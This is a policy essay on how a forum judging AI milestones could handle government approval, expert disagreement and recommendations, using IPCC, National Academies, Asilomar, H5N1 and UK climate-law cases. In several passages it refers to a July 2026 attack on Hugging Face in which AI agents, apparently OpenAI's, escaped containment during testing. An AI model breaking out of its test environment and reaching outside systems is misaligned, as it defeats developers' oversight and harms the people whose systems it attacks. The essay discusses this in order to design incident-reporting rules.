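### Whether approval weakens the findings

In 1995 scientists and delegates from major oil-exporting nations spent two days on which adjective should describe the human influence on the climate. The draft called it "appreciable" and the final summary called it "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann's account in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. The change matters because a discernible influence can still be small.

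*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53%. The paper also classifies all 886 changes to one summary. IPCC authors made 598 of them before the approval meeting, many in response to governments' written comments, and these mostly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance and the emphasis given to particular findings.

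The exceptions were politically sensitive. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income disappeared. That year's synthesis report lost a box of information relevant to the central goal of the UN climate convention.

Mach and colleagues were not neutral, since three of the four (Mach, Mastrandrea and Field) had helped write the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty. The team also chose to study most closely the summary it knew best. Word counts can't distinguish a useful explanation from a series of caveats. But the deletions the team found are hard to explain as improvements in clarity, and they fit De Pryck's account of governments protecting their positions in climate negotiations.

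Some findings survived strong opposition. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected in 2013 to the carbon budget, which links the world's total carbon dioxide emissions to the warming they cause. It was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. The summary's authors had anticipated the objections from review comments and prepared for them. Mach and colleagues found that the passages on cumulative emissions nearly doubled in length. Quartz reported that in 2023 Saudi Arabia tried and failed to delete "adverse" from a reference to the observed adverse impacts of climate change.

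Approval can also give findings political force, because a government has trouble disputing a sentence it has already agreed to. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. But after approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a move to "welcome" the report at that year's climate summit.

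On this evidence, government approval does little damage to findings about the physical world but much more to findings about who is responsible or whether a policy worked. This is a problem for a forum that judges AI milestones, because its findings would often concern a particular company's model. Governments might approve a paragraph on the general risks of AI agents but delete a table showing which companies' agents escaped.

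### The fight over the seventh assessment

Since 2024, governments have been unable to agree even on when to publish the IPCC's next set of reports. In Istanbul that January, they decided to publish the three main reports in 2028 or 2029 and left the exact dates for later (Hindustan Times, *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*). The scientists leading the work proposed finishing all three by September 2028, in time for a UN climate summit that November, where governments will review their progress. Robert Vautard, one of those scientists, said governments typically approve such timelines in "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026).

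Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want the second and third reports in 2029. They say that reviewers need more time and that a hurried process would exclude researchers from poorer countries, who work on the reports unpaid and have fewer resources to publish the studies that authors assess. Supporters of the earlier date suspect that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Both explanations can be true. Kenya is not a major oil producer, and its representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, also argued that a very quick process would not be inclusive.

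In October 2026, a meeting in Addis Ababa became the sixth to fail to set dates for the IPCC's reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Zambia argued that the reports could be ready in time without excluding anyone if the IPCC avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support. Another proposal was to pay for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat estimated could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. The meeting ran past its scheduled end, and delegates from small countries had to leave to catch their flights. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended it without a decision on the timetable or the budget. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors then signed a letter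 promising to continue working.

On December 4, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the report timetable (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). They are due to meet next in Singapore in March 2027.

When every government has to agree on a publication date, the ones that want a delay have an advantage, because each failed meeting delays publication. A forum can avoid this by fixing its publication dates in its founding mandate. The UN's AI panel has this protection because the General Assembly has told it to report every year.

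### What a yearly report gives up

Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and one from IPBES, the biodiversity platform, takes about three, while the UN's AI panel has one year.

IPBES keeps the main features of the climate procedure. Its member governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters, according to the IPBES guide to producing assessments. Governments can also send written comments between eight and two weeks before the meeting, which help the authors prepare but do not lead to another draft. In the climate summary that Mach and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of the changes came at that stage. Skipping the extra draft saves time but probably leaves more for the meeting to resolve.

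The UN panel has much less time than the IPCC. It released its first report about 20 weeks after its members' terms began, and two reviews of the IPCC's usual length would have taken 16 of those weeks. Its brief on the July attack came out less than four weeks after the main investigations, whereas the shortest normal IPCC review lasts six weeks. Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

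The biggest loss is the second review, in which experts can check whether the authors fixed the mistakes found in the first or introduced new ones. A short deadline also favours reviewers at rich institutions, who can drop other work at a few days' notice. However, the UN panel can correct an error in the next annual report, while a mistake in a climate report may go uncorrected for six years or more.

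A forum could recover some of the lost scrutiny after publication by inviting comments for eight weeks, answering them publicly, and issuing a corrected edition. Readers would have to accept that the first edition might change, so the forum should wait for the comments before basing a milestone declaration on it.

### How much say governments wanted

The UN panel is also fast because it doesn't need government approval, a point countries argued about when they created it. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating its experts. Northern countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

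Each side had a reasonable concern. At the IPCC, governments have been able to weaken or remove paragraphs they found inconvenient. But a country with no major AI company and few AI researchers has little influence over the evidence, and a formal link would give it some. Oweke represented one side, so northern negotiators might describe their position differently than he does.

Governments also tried to protect the panel from the UN itself. UN agencies compete for shrinking donations, and Oweke says some lobby governments for larger mandates or give self-serving advice about the rules. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They chose to draw that help from several agencies with AI mandates because they were unwilling to leave it to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

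### The Oxford proposal

During those negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, offered a compromise, published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. It has three layers:

- An advisory council of 40 member states
- An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government
- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals

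The UN Secretary-General would propose the committee's members, and the council would approve them. At most three experts in each working group, or 15% to 20% of its members, could have ties to industry. Companies and civil society would each have their own council to advise the committee.

Every six months, each working group would publish a preliminary draft once its members approved it, then a final version after consulting the expert committee. The committee would write the annual report. The states on the council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions or change the wording, as long as two-thirds supported each amendment. They would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote.

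Suppose the experts find that leading developers cannot reliably contain their most capable agents, and a powerful state that is home to several of those developers rejects the finding. If all 40 members vote, the state needs 27 votes to delete the finding. If it falls short, it can still explain its objection in a footnote. By then a working group may already have published the finding in a preliminary draft, so anyone who compared the two texts would notice a deletion.

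The design handles a single state's objection well, because the state can disagree in public without stopping the report, and readers can see both the finding and the objection. The vote on the whole report is more dangerous. Fourteen states can't delete a sentence, but they can block the two-thirds majority that the report needs, so they could demand the deletion in exchange for their votes. The forum could prevent this by publishing the experts' report whatever the result and letting the council vote only on whether to endorse it.

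Another weakness is that 27 states could rewrite a scientific finding that the experts still believe. IPCC authors have an effective veto over such changes, and the published summary of the Oxford proposal mentions no equivalent. The proposal could easily add one by letting states amend the report's explanations and emphasis but requiring the expert committee's consent for any change to a factual claim.

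No voting rule can stop a powerful state from leaving a forum. The United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left the IPCC in January 2026 despite the control it had through line-by-line approval. A dissenting footnote at least gives a government a less drastic way to object than leaving.

### When the experts themselves disagree

Experts, like governments, can deadlock a forum. Suppose a forum asks 20 experts how likely it is that an AI system nobody can stop will cause a major disaster within ten years. Twelve say 2% and eight say 30%.

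If the forum requires consensus, all 20 can agree that the disaster is "unlikely", because the IPCC's term covers anything up to 33%. The statement is accurate, but it hides a fifteenfold difference in their estimates and could lead to the wrong response. Given the costs in the earlier example of a model that might break into networks, a 2% chance justified a public notice and a 30% chance justified delaying the release.

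A majority vote gives a clearer answer. The statement that the chance is below 5% would pass by 12 votes to 8. But if three members of the majority retired and people who agreed with the minority replaced them, the forum would announce the opposite with no new evidence about AI. Averaging doesn't help much either, because the mean is about 13%, which none of the experts estimated.

The third option is to publish both estimates, along with how many experts support each and why they differ. For example, one group may think that developers will notice a dangerous system in time, while the other expects the system to hide its intentions. Researchers can then look for evidence on that point. This option is also the closest to the IPCC's formal rules. IPCC authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, according to slides from a 2025 talk by Skea,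 published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists.

Published dissent is easy to abuse. A company could pay for a sceptic on every subject, and journalists might treat one footnote as evidence of a divided field. The forum can limit this by requiring dissenters to cite evidence, sign their statement, and name a result that would change their minds. The IPCC's requirement that a competing view have "significant scientific or technical support" also helps limit such abuse.

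A forum can still settle some questions by vote. The IPCC's governing principles (2013) allow formal decision rules for procedural questions when consensus fails, but require differing views on a report to be explained and, on request, recorded. A forum could likewise vote on which test to commission or when to meet, and publish its experts' full range of estimates on scientific questions. Declaring a milestone is harder, because the answer has to be yes or no. The forum could require two-thirds of the members who have no stake in the result to agree on an answer. If they did not, the forum would report the milestone as undetermined and say what evidence might settle it.

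## Making recommendations that are acted on

Some forums are not allowed to make recommendations. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the American government, run many forums and roundtables where officials, companies and researchers meet. One forum has discussed food safety and nutrition since 1993. According to the National Academies' *Food Forum*, forums cannot give advice or recommendations to a government agency or any other organisation, and their purpose is "to illuminate issues, not to resolve them".

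### Why the Academies separate meeting from advising

When an agency wants advice, the National Academies appoint a temporary committee of experts with a written task. The committee agrees on a report, which usually contains recommendations. A workshop produces only proceedings, which record what individual speakers said. For example, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the proceedings of a 2019 meeting of 45 AI experts, notes that some participants recommended more research on how AI would affect workers. A reader can't tell how many of them agreed, and nobody in particular was supposed to do the research.

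The separation is partly for legal reasons. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates outside groups that advise federal agencies and requires most of them to meet in public. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the act covered an Academy committee on the care of laboratory animals. The Academy asked Congress for relief, according to *Federal Research*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO. That December, Congress excluded Academy committees from the act.

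The exclusion came with conditions, set out in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. An agency may not use an Academy committee's advice if any federal agency or official managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must publish the members' names and invite comments on them. It must try to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless it discloses the conflict and considers it unavoidable. Meetings where outsiders give evidence are normally open to the public, but the committee can deliberate in private.

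The Academies' own rule, not the statute, forbids forums to make recommendations. The rule is understandable, because if an agency head helped write advice to their own agency, nobody could be sure the advice was independent.

Company funding causes a similar problem. The Food Forum's sponsors include Coca-Cola, General Mills and Mars, as well as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them. Bringing them together is useful for finding out what each side knows about sugar, but the group is poorly suited to deciding what a label should say about it.

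### A forum of universities, companies and government

The closest existing model of a forum with members from all three sectors is the Academies' Government-University-Industry Research Roundtable (GUIRR). The Academies founded it in 1984 and added philanthropy to its name in 2024. Its council includes the heads of the main federal research agencies, university presidents, and company chief executives. Appointed members serve staggered three-year terms, while agency heads stay as long as they hold office.

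Agency heads also name alternates, mostly senior civil servants who keep their jobs when the president changes, so the roundtable doesn't lose all its government contacts at once. GUIRR's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) also describes how universities and companies joined in pairs, which kept the two sectors equal in number. These partners paid dues, and federal agencies provided the rest of the support.

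The National Academies' *Government-University-Industry-Philanthropy Research Roundtable* explains that the roundtable cannot make formal recommendations or give agencies specific advice because federal leaders take part. Instead, it tries to get results by having its members change things in their own organisations. Its full membership meets three times a year behind closed doors. Any member can propose a project, but it goes ahead only if someone agrees to champion it.

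In one early GUIRR project, nobody had to send federal agencies a recommendation, because their own officials were running trials of simpler funding rules. In the 1980s, federal rules often prevented universities from carrying research money over from one year to the next. Researchers rushed to spend what was left, and some students lost their funding halfway through a degree. In 1986 GUIRR helped launch a trial of simpler rules in Florida. It grew into the Federal Demonstration Partnership, which by 2016 had 154 institutions and 10 federal agencies as members. According to GUIRR, much of the partnership's work has led to tangible changes in the agencies' systems.

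This method suits problems that everyone present wants to solve. Universities and agencies both gain from less paperwork. An AI company and its regulator might likewise test a common form for reporting incidents, but the company would be less eager to push for a trial that could delay its next product.

GUIRR also doesn't track anything over time. Its three meetings in 2016 were about infrastructure security, smart cities and new manufacturing technology. When it turned to AI policy, the planned result was a summary of the discussion, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence at the Nexus of Collaboration, Competition, and Change*. The staff saw another weakness in GUIRR's official mission, which was "to convene". The 2016 report warned that this implied success meant more or longer meetings, and the staff wrote an unofficial mission statement about solving problems instead.

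A standing forum on AI could copy the National Academies' division of labour. Officials and company engineers would belong to the forum that tracks indicators, and a separate committee without them would use the forum's evidence to write recommendations. The Academies are trying something in between with their *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, still being formed in 2026. It will hold public sessions while a small group of experts writes papers on good practice for publishers, funders and governments.

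### Asilomar and the NIH committee

Biology has a longer record of what happens to advice. In July 1974 an Academy committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The letter asked scientists to postpone some experiments until they understood the risks better. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so in October.

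The letter's third request was for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. The NIH had already created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which met for the first time the following day. Asilomar gave the committee a starting point for its work.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) proposed resuming most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. At the lowest level, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. Many experiments would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone some experiments, including the copying of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

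The statement acknowledged that many of its risk assessments were guesses. It called for strict standards at first, which scientists would adjust as they learned more, and suggested annual workshops to reassess the dangers. But it could only "urge individual scientists" to follow its proposals until national bodies wrote their own rules.

The NIH published such rules in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including experiments the NIH did not fund. The committee could only advise the NIH, but scientists who ignored the resulting guidelines could lose funding their laboratories depended on.

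Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. The NIH concluded that he had broken its rules, and he lost research grants. Companies that did not take NIH money could ignore the NIH's guidelines, though many followed them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits.

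The rules then loosened, as the statement had anticipated. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infection concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into these bacteria, gave them to mice, and found that the bacteria were much less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

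People accept strict rules more readily if the rules become easier to satisfy over time, but someone has to produce the evidence for easing them. The Asilomar statement noted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild, so others would have to help. An AI forum that recommended a temporary restriction would need to specify which experiments could end it and find someone to pay for them.

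### What happened to the committee in 2019

In the 1980s the committee moved on to gene therapy, which puts genetic material into patients. It reviewed proposed trials in public, and for some years a trial at an NIH-funded institution needed the NIH's approval as well as the FDA's. The NIH gave up this power in 1997 because the FDA already had legal authority over the trials.

Two years later an 18-year-old patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the NIH then asked for reports from trials that used the same type of virus, researchers reported 691 serious adverse events. They had reported only 39 of these earlier, although the guidelines required them to report such events. The threat of losing funding had worked well against experiments that everyone could see, but it had not ensured that researchers reported adverse events.

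By 2016 the NIH had narrowed the committee's public reviews on the recommendation of a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies. The NIH ended the reviews in April 2019. NIH (2019) explained that researchers were sending the same protocols and safety reports to two agencies, which no other area of clinical research had to do. The agency saw too little evidence that gene therapy still needed special treatment.

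The NIH kept the committee but renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to discuss emerging biotechnologies in general. It no longer had a formal role in overseeing gene therapy or laboratory safety.

The NIH received 43 comments on this plan. Some warned that gene editing had introduced new unknowns and that no other body discussed trials so openly. Others said local safety committees lacked the expertise to work alone. A few wanted the committee's role to stay in the NIH guidelines because they thought a charter would protect it less. The NIH answered each point in its notice. It rejected most objections but agreed to publish guidance on which documents local committees might review.

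Its argument about duplication is convincing, at least for ordinary trials. Duplication is a weaker reason to give up public discussion, because the FDA keeps much of what it learns about unapproved products confidential. If a regulator takes over part of an AI forum's work, the forum can drop the duplicate reviews and still publish what the regulator can't.

### The H5N1 papers

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had fewer ways to get its recommendations acted on than the NIH committee. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The teams sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

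The American government asked the board to review the papers before publication. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced this advice in December 2011 and sent it to the authors and journals, who were not legally bound to follow it. The journals agreed to delay publication, provided that the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. Flu researchers began a voluntary pause in similar experiments in January 2012.

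The government couldn't find a workable way to share the details selectively. Someone would have had to decide which researchers in which countries qualified, and then stop hundreds of them from passing the information on. In February 2012 an expert meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider the revised papers. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, and officials presented new information about the benefits for disease surveillance. The members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The NIH accepted the advice in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

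Changing a recommendation when the evidence changes is reasonable, and the revised papers answered some of the board's questions. But one member, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter to the NIH that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. The board could not easily refute this, because the NIH had paid for both studies and also ran the board's meetings. The board did not meet from late 2012 until October 2014.

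The board's first recommendation also depended on a system for sharing secrets, and nobody had built one. Its members could have asked officials beforehand whether such a system was possible. A forum might similarly ask AI labs to publish a safety finding but withhold the method, and it would first need to know who could receive the method and how.

### The genome editing summits

In December 2015 the US Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers were most worried about editing embryos that would become children, because the changes could pass to later generations. They called it "irresponsible to proceed" until researchers had settled the main safety questions and society broadly agreed that a proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted the academies to create a continuing international forum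 on the subject.

Their statement did not name an authority that should stop such an experiment or specify consequences for a scientist who went ahead. The same month, however, the US Congress barred the FDA from spending money on reviewing applications to create children from edited embryos, so such a trial could not lawfully begin in the United States. Congress has renewed the ban every year.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was already working to create gene-edited babies. News of his experiment broke on November 25, 2018, two days before the second summit opened in Hong Kong. He had edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls had been born. When he spoke at the summit, scientists criticised his secrecy, his account of the parents' consent, and the lack of medical need for the procedure. The organisers called his work irresponsible.

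The 2015 statement did not prevent the kind of experiment it addressed. The advice may even have been easy to misread. In 2017 a consensus committee of the US Academies concluded that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui presented this as support for his plans. Several scientists in the United States had heard about those plans, and some tried to dissuade him, but they had no obvious body to warn.

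Chinese rules dating from 2003 prohibited what he did but carried no strong penalties. The summit's condemnation helped make the case an international embarrassment, but the punishment came from a court in Shenzhen, which sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

The summits may still have deterred more cautious scientists. Only three children from He's experiment are publicly known, and no country has approved a trial. No one can tell how much of this restraint came from the statements, since many countries had laws against such work and the technique remains unsafe. At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers said that editing embryos for reproduction "remains unacceptable at this time". By then an international commission had recommended a standing scientific panel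 and a way for people to report worrying research, which might have helped those who knew about He's work.

### Britain's duty to respond

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 deals with unanswered advice more directly. It set up the Climate Change Committee, a small group of experts with its own staff, and requires governments to set carbon budgets, which limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions over successive five-year periods. Ministers normally have to set each budget about twelve years before it starts.

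Ministers must obtain the committee's advice and take it into account before they set a budget. If they choose a different figure, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on the country's progress by June 30 each year, and the government must answer by October 15. This kind of rule, called a duty to respond, requires the recipient of advice to answer it publicly within a set time, but not to agree with it.

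Governments adopted the level the committee recommended for each of the first six carbon budgets, which run to 2037. In 2011 the Treasury worried about the cost of the fourth, and the cabinet accepted the figure only after agreeing to review it in 2014. The committee then advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a weaker budget, and the government kept it. In 2019 the committee recommended a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made it law within two months.

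The government has acted on the committee's policy advice much less often. In July 2019 the committee reported that the government had delivered only one of the 25 main actions recommended a year earlier and had not made even partial progress on ten others. The government had responded to the recommendations on time, as the act required, but a response can consist of a promise to consult.

The difference is informative because the advisers, the government and the act were the same in both cases. Ministers must set a carbon budget in a legal order by a fixed date, so they have to choose a number and explain it if it differs from the committee's. A recommendation to insulate more homes doesn't force a decision in this way, so ministers can agree with it every October without acting on it.

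Courts have closed some of this gap. The act also requires the government to have policies that will let it meet the budgets and to explain them to Parliament. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy lacked enough detail, and in May 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful as well. The judges were enforcing these duties, not the committee's recommendations, but campaigners used the committee's published analysis to help show where the plans fell short.

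None of this proves that the committee caused Britain's emissions to fall. The country met its early budgets partly because of the 2008 recession and the closure of coal power stations, and for many years all the main parties supported the act.

### What separates heeded from ignored advice

Whether the recommendations in these cases were acted on depended in large part on whether they had a named recipient, a means of influence such as funding or law, a deadline, and a public reply.

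| Advice | Recipient | Lever | Deadline | Reply required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | Scientists and institutions with NIH grants | Loss of funding | Applied to current grants | No | Experiments mostly complied; much reporting did not |
| Leaving details out of the H5N1 papers | US government, then authors and journals | None over the journals | None | No | Journals waited; the board reversed itself |
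| 2015 genome summit | Scientists and countries in general | None | None | No | He Jiankui went ahead |
| UK carbon budgets | UK government | A legal order | Fixed by law | Reasons for any different level | First six accepted |
| UK policy advice, 2018 | UK government | Public pressure | October 15, for the reply only | Yes | One of 25 actions delivered in a year |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. The Berg letter of 1974 had a named recipient but no lever, deadline or duty to reply, yet the NIH acted within three months. It helped that the request was easy to meet and that the NIH's director wanted advice. The conditions matter more when the recipient would prefer to do nothing.

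Leverage over the recipients seems to matter most. The NIH's grants gave it power over scientists who disagreed with it, while policy advice in Britain shows that a reply alone achieves little. Still, replying takes a government almost no effort, so a commitment to reply is the easiest condition for a new forum to obtain. A reply also leaves a record. If a minister rejects a safeguard because it is too expensive, researchers can check the cost, and a later minister can see whether the reason still holds.

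These conditions don't apply to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which makes no recommendations. SMPAG, which plans responses to asteroid threats, is better placed than most advisers to have its advice acted on, because its members include the space agencies that would carry it out.

### A specimen recommendation

After the July attack on Hugging Face, a forum might have written, "Developers should ensure that AI agents remain contained during testing, and should report failures promptly." Almost every developer would agree with this recommendation, including those whose agents had just escaped, but it would be hard to act on because it doesn't specify which developers must act or by what date, and "promptly" could mean a week or a year.

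Canada is a plausible recipient for a stronger version, since it led the joint statement of September 2026 and wants a new safety body. The forum's recommending committee could write:

> The Government of Canada should buy access to frontier models only from developers that report every containment failure to a public registry within 15 days of discovering it. A containment failure occurs when an AI agent under test reaches a system outside its test environment without permission. The rule should apply to contracts signed on or after July 1, 2027, and end after two years unless the government renews it. By April 30, 2027, the minister responsible for AI should publish a reply that accepts the recommendation, rejects it or proposes an alternative, and gives reasons for the decision.

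The minister could apply the rule through the government's own spending, without a new law. The 15-day deadline matches California's usual limit for reporting critical safety incidents, but the rule's definition would include break-ins that hurt nobody. The expiry date follows the spirit of Asilomar. If two years of reports showed that most failures were trivial, the government could let the rule lapse or limit it to serious ones.

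Suppose the rule had covered OpenAI in 2026. The company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, so its report would have been due on August 4, about three weeks before the investigators published theirs. The rule would help less with failures that a developer hasn't noticed. Gelsinger's case suggests that some developers wouldn't report even the failures they noticed, so the contract should let an outside evaluator compare the registry with the company's logs.

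A bigger weakness is that Canada is a small customer. The NIH paid for so much American biology that universities could hardly refuse its terms, whereas frontier developers get most of their money from investors and private customers. A company could stop selling to the Canadian government. If all the governments that backed the September call for controls on frontier models put the same clause in their contracts, a developer that refused would lose far more business.

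The deadline for a reply has no legal force either, because a forum can't impose a duty on a government. Canada would have to accept that duty in the forum's founding agreement or, as Britain did, in a statute. Until then, the forum could publish a list of its recommendations with the date and substance of each reply, leaving a blank where none came.

The minister might reply that Canada needs the best models for cyber defence and can't risk excluding a supplier. That would be a serious reason, and the forum could respond to it. The committee could propose an exemption for defence contracts, or ask suppliers how many of them would really refuse.

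### Advice with force becomes political

Critics could object that letting the forum's recommendations affect contracts or laws would damage the forum. Companies would have more reason to lobby its members, and governments would have more reason to choose members who agree with them. Officials may also stop speaking frankly. GUIRR's closed meetings work partly because nobody has to follow a recommendation afterward.

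In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee concluded that Scotland's target of cutting emissions by 75% by 2030 was no longer credible. The Scottish government dropped the target in April, its coalition with the Greens broke up, and First Minister Humza Yousaf announced his resignation within days. In October 2025 the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which her party had supported in 2008. Ministers also left the committee without a permanent chair for about two years from 2023.

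Scotland's case is less clear because the committee had originally advised a cut of 70%, and the Scottish Parliament chose 75%. The later crisis came from setting a higher target than advised without the policies to reach it. Weaker advice wouldn't have made that target easier to meet.

A body that can only advise can still be drawn into politics. The biosecurity board had no power to give orders, but its members still quarrelled over whether officials had arranged the result. The United States did not support the UN panel, despite its limited mandate. Governments sometimes create advisory committees to move a controversial subject out of a politically charged setting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2016). Such a move may calm an argument about the evidence, but it can't settle who should bear the costs.

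Consistent procedures can at least make it harder to accuse a forum of bias. An IBM Center for The Business of Government study of the FDA's advisory committees found that effective advice depended on being consistent about which issues go to the committee, wording the questions reliably, and allowing enough time for free deliberation. The H5N1 dispute involved several of these factors. If the board had chosen its own speakers under a published rule, Osterholm's complaint would have been easier to answer.

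A duty to respond also gives a committee less power than the objection implies. The committee can make a minister explain a decision, but the minister, who can lose an election, still makes it. Giving the committee control over contracts or releases would be much harder to defend, because voters couldn't remove its members.

Some political influence will remain, so the forum should protect the work it would harm most. The people who track indicators and judge milestones should have their own budget and mandate, separate from the committee that makes recommendations. If a new government then abolished the committee or repealed its duty to respond, the measurements would continue, and a later government that wanted advice would have a record to work from.
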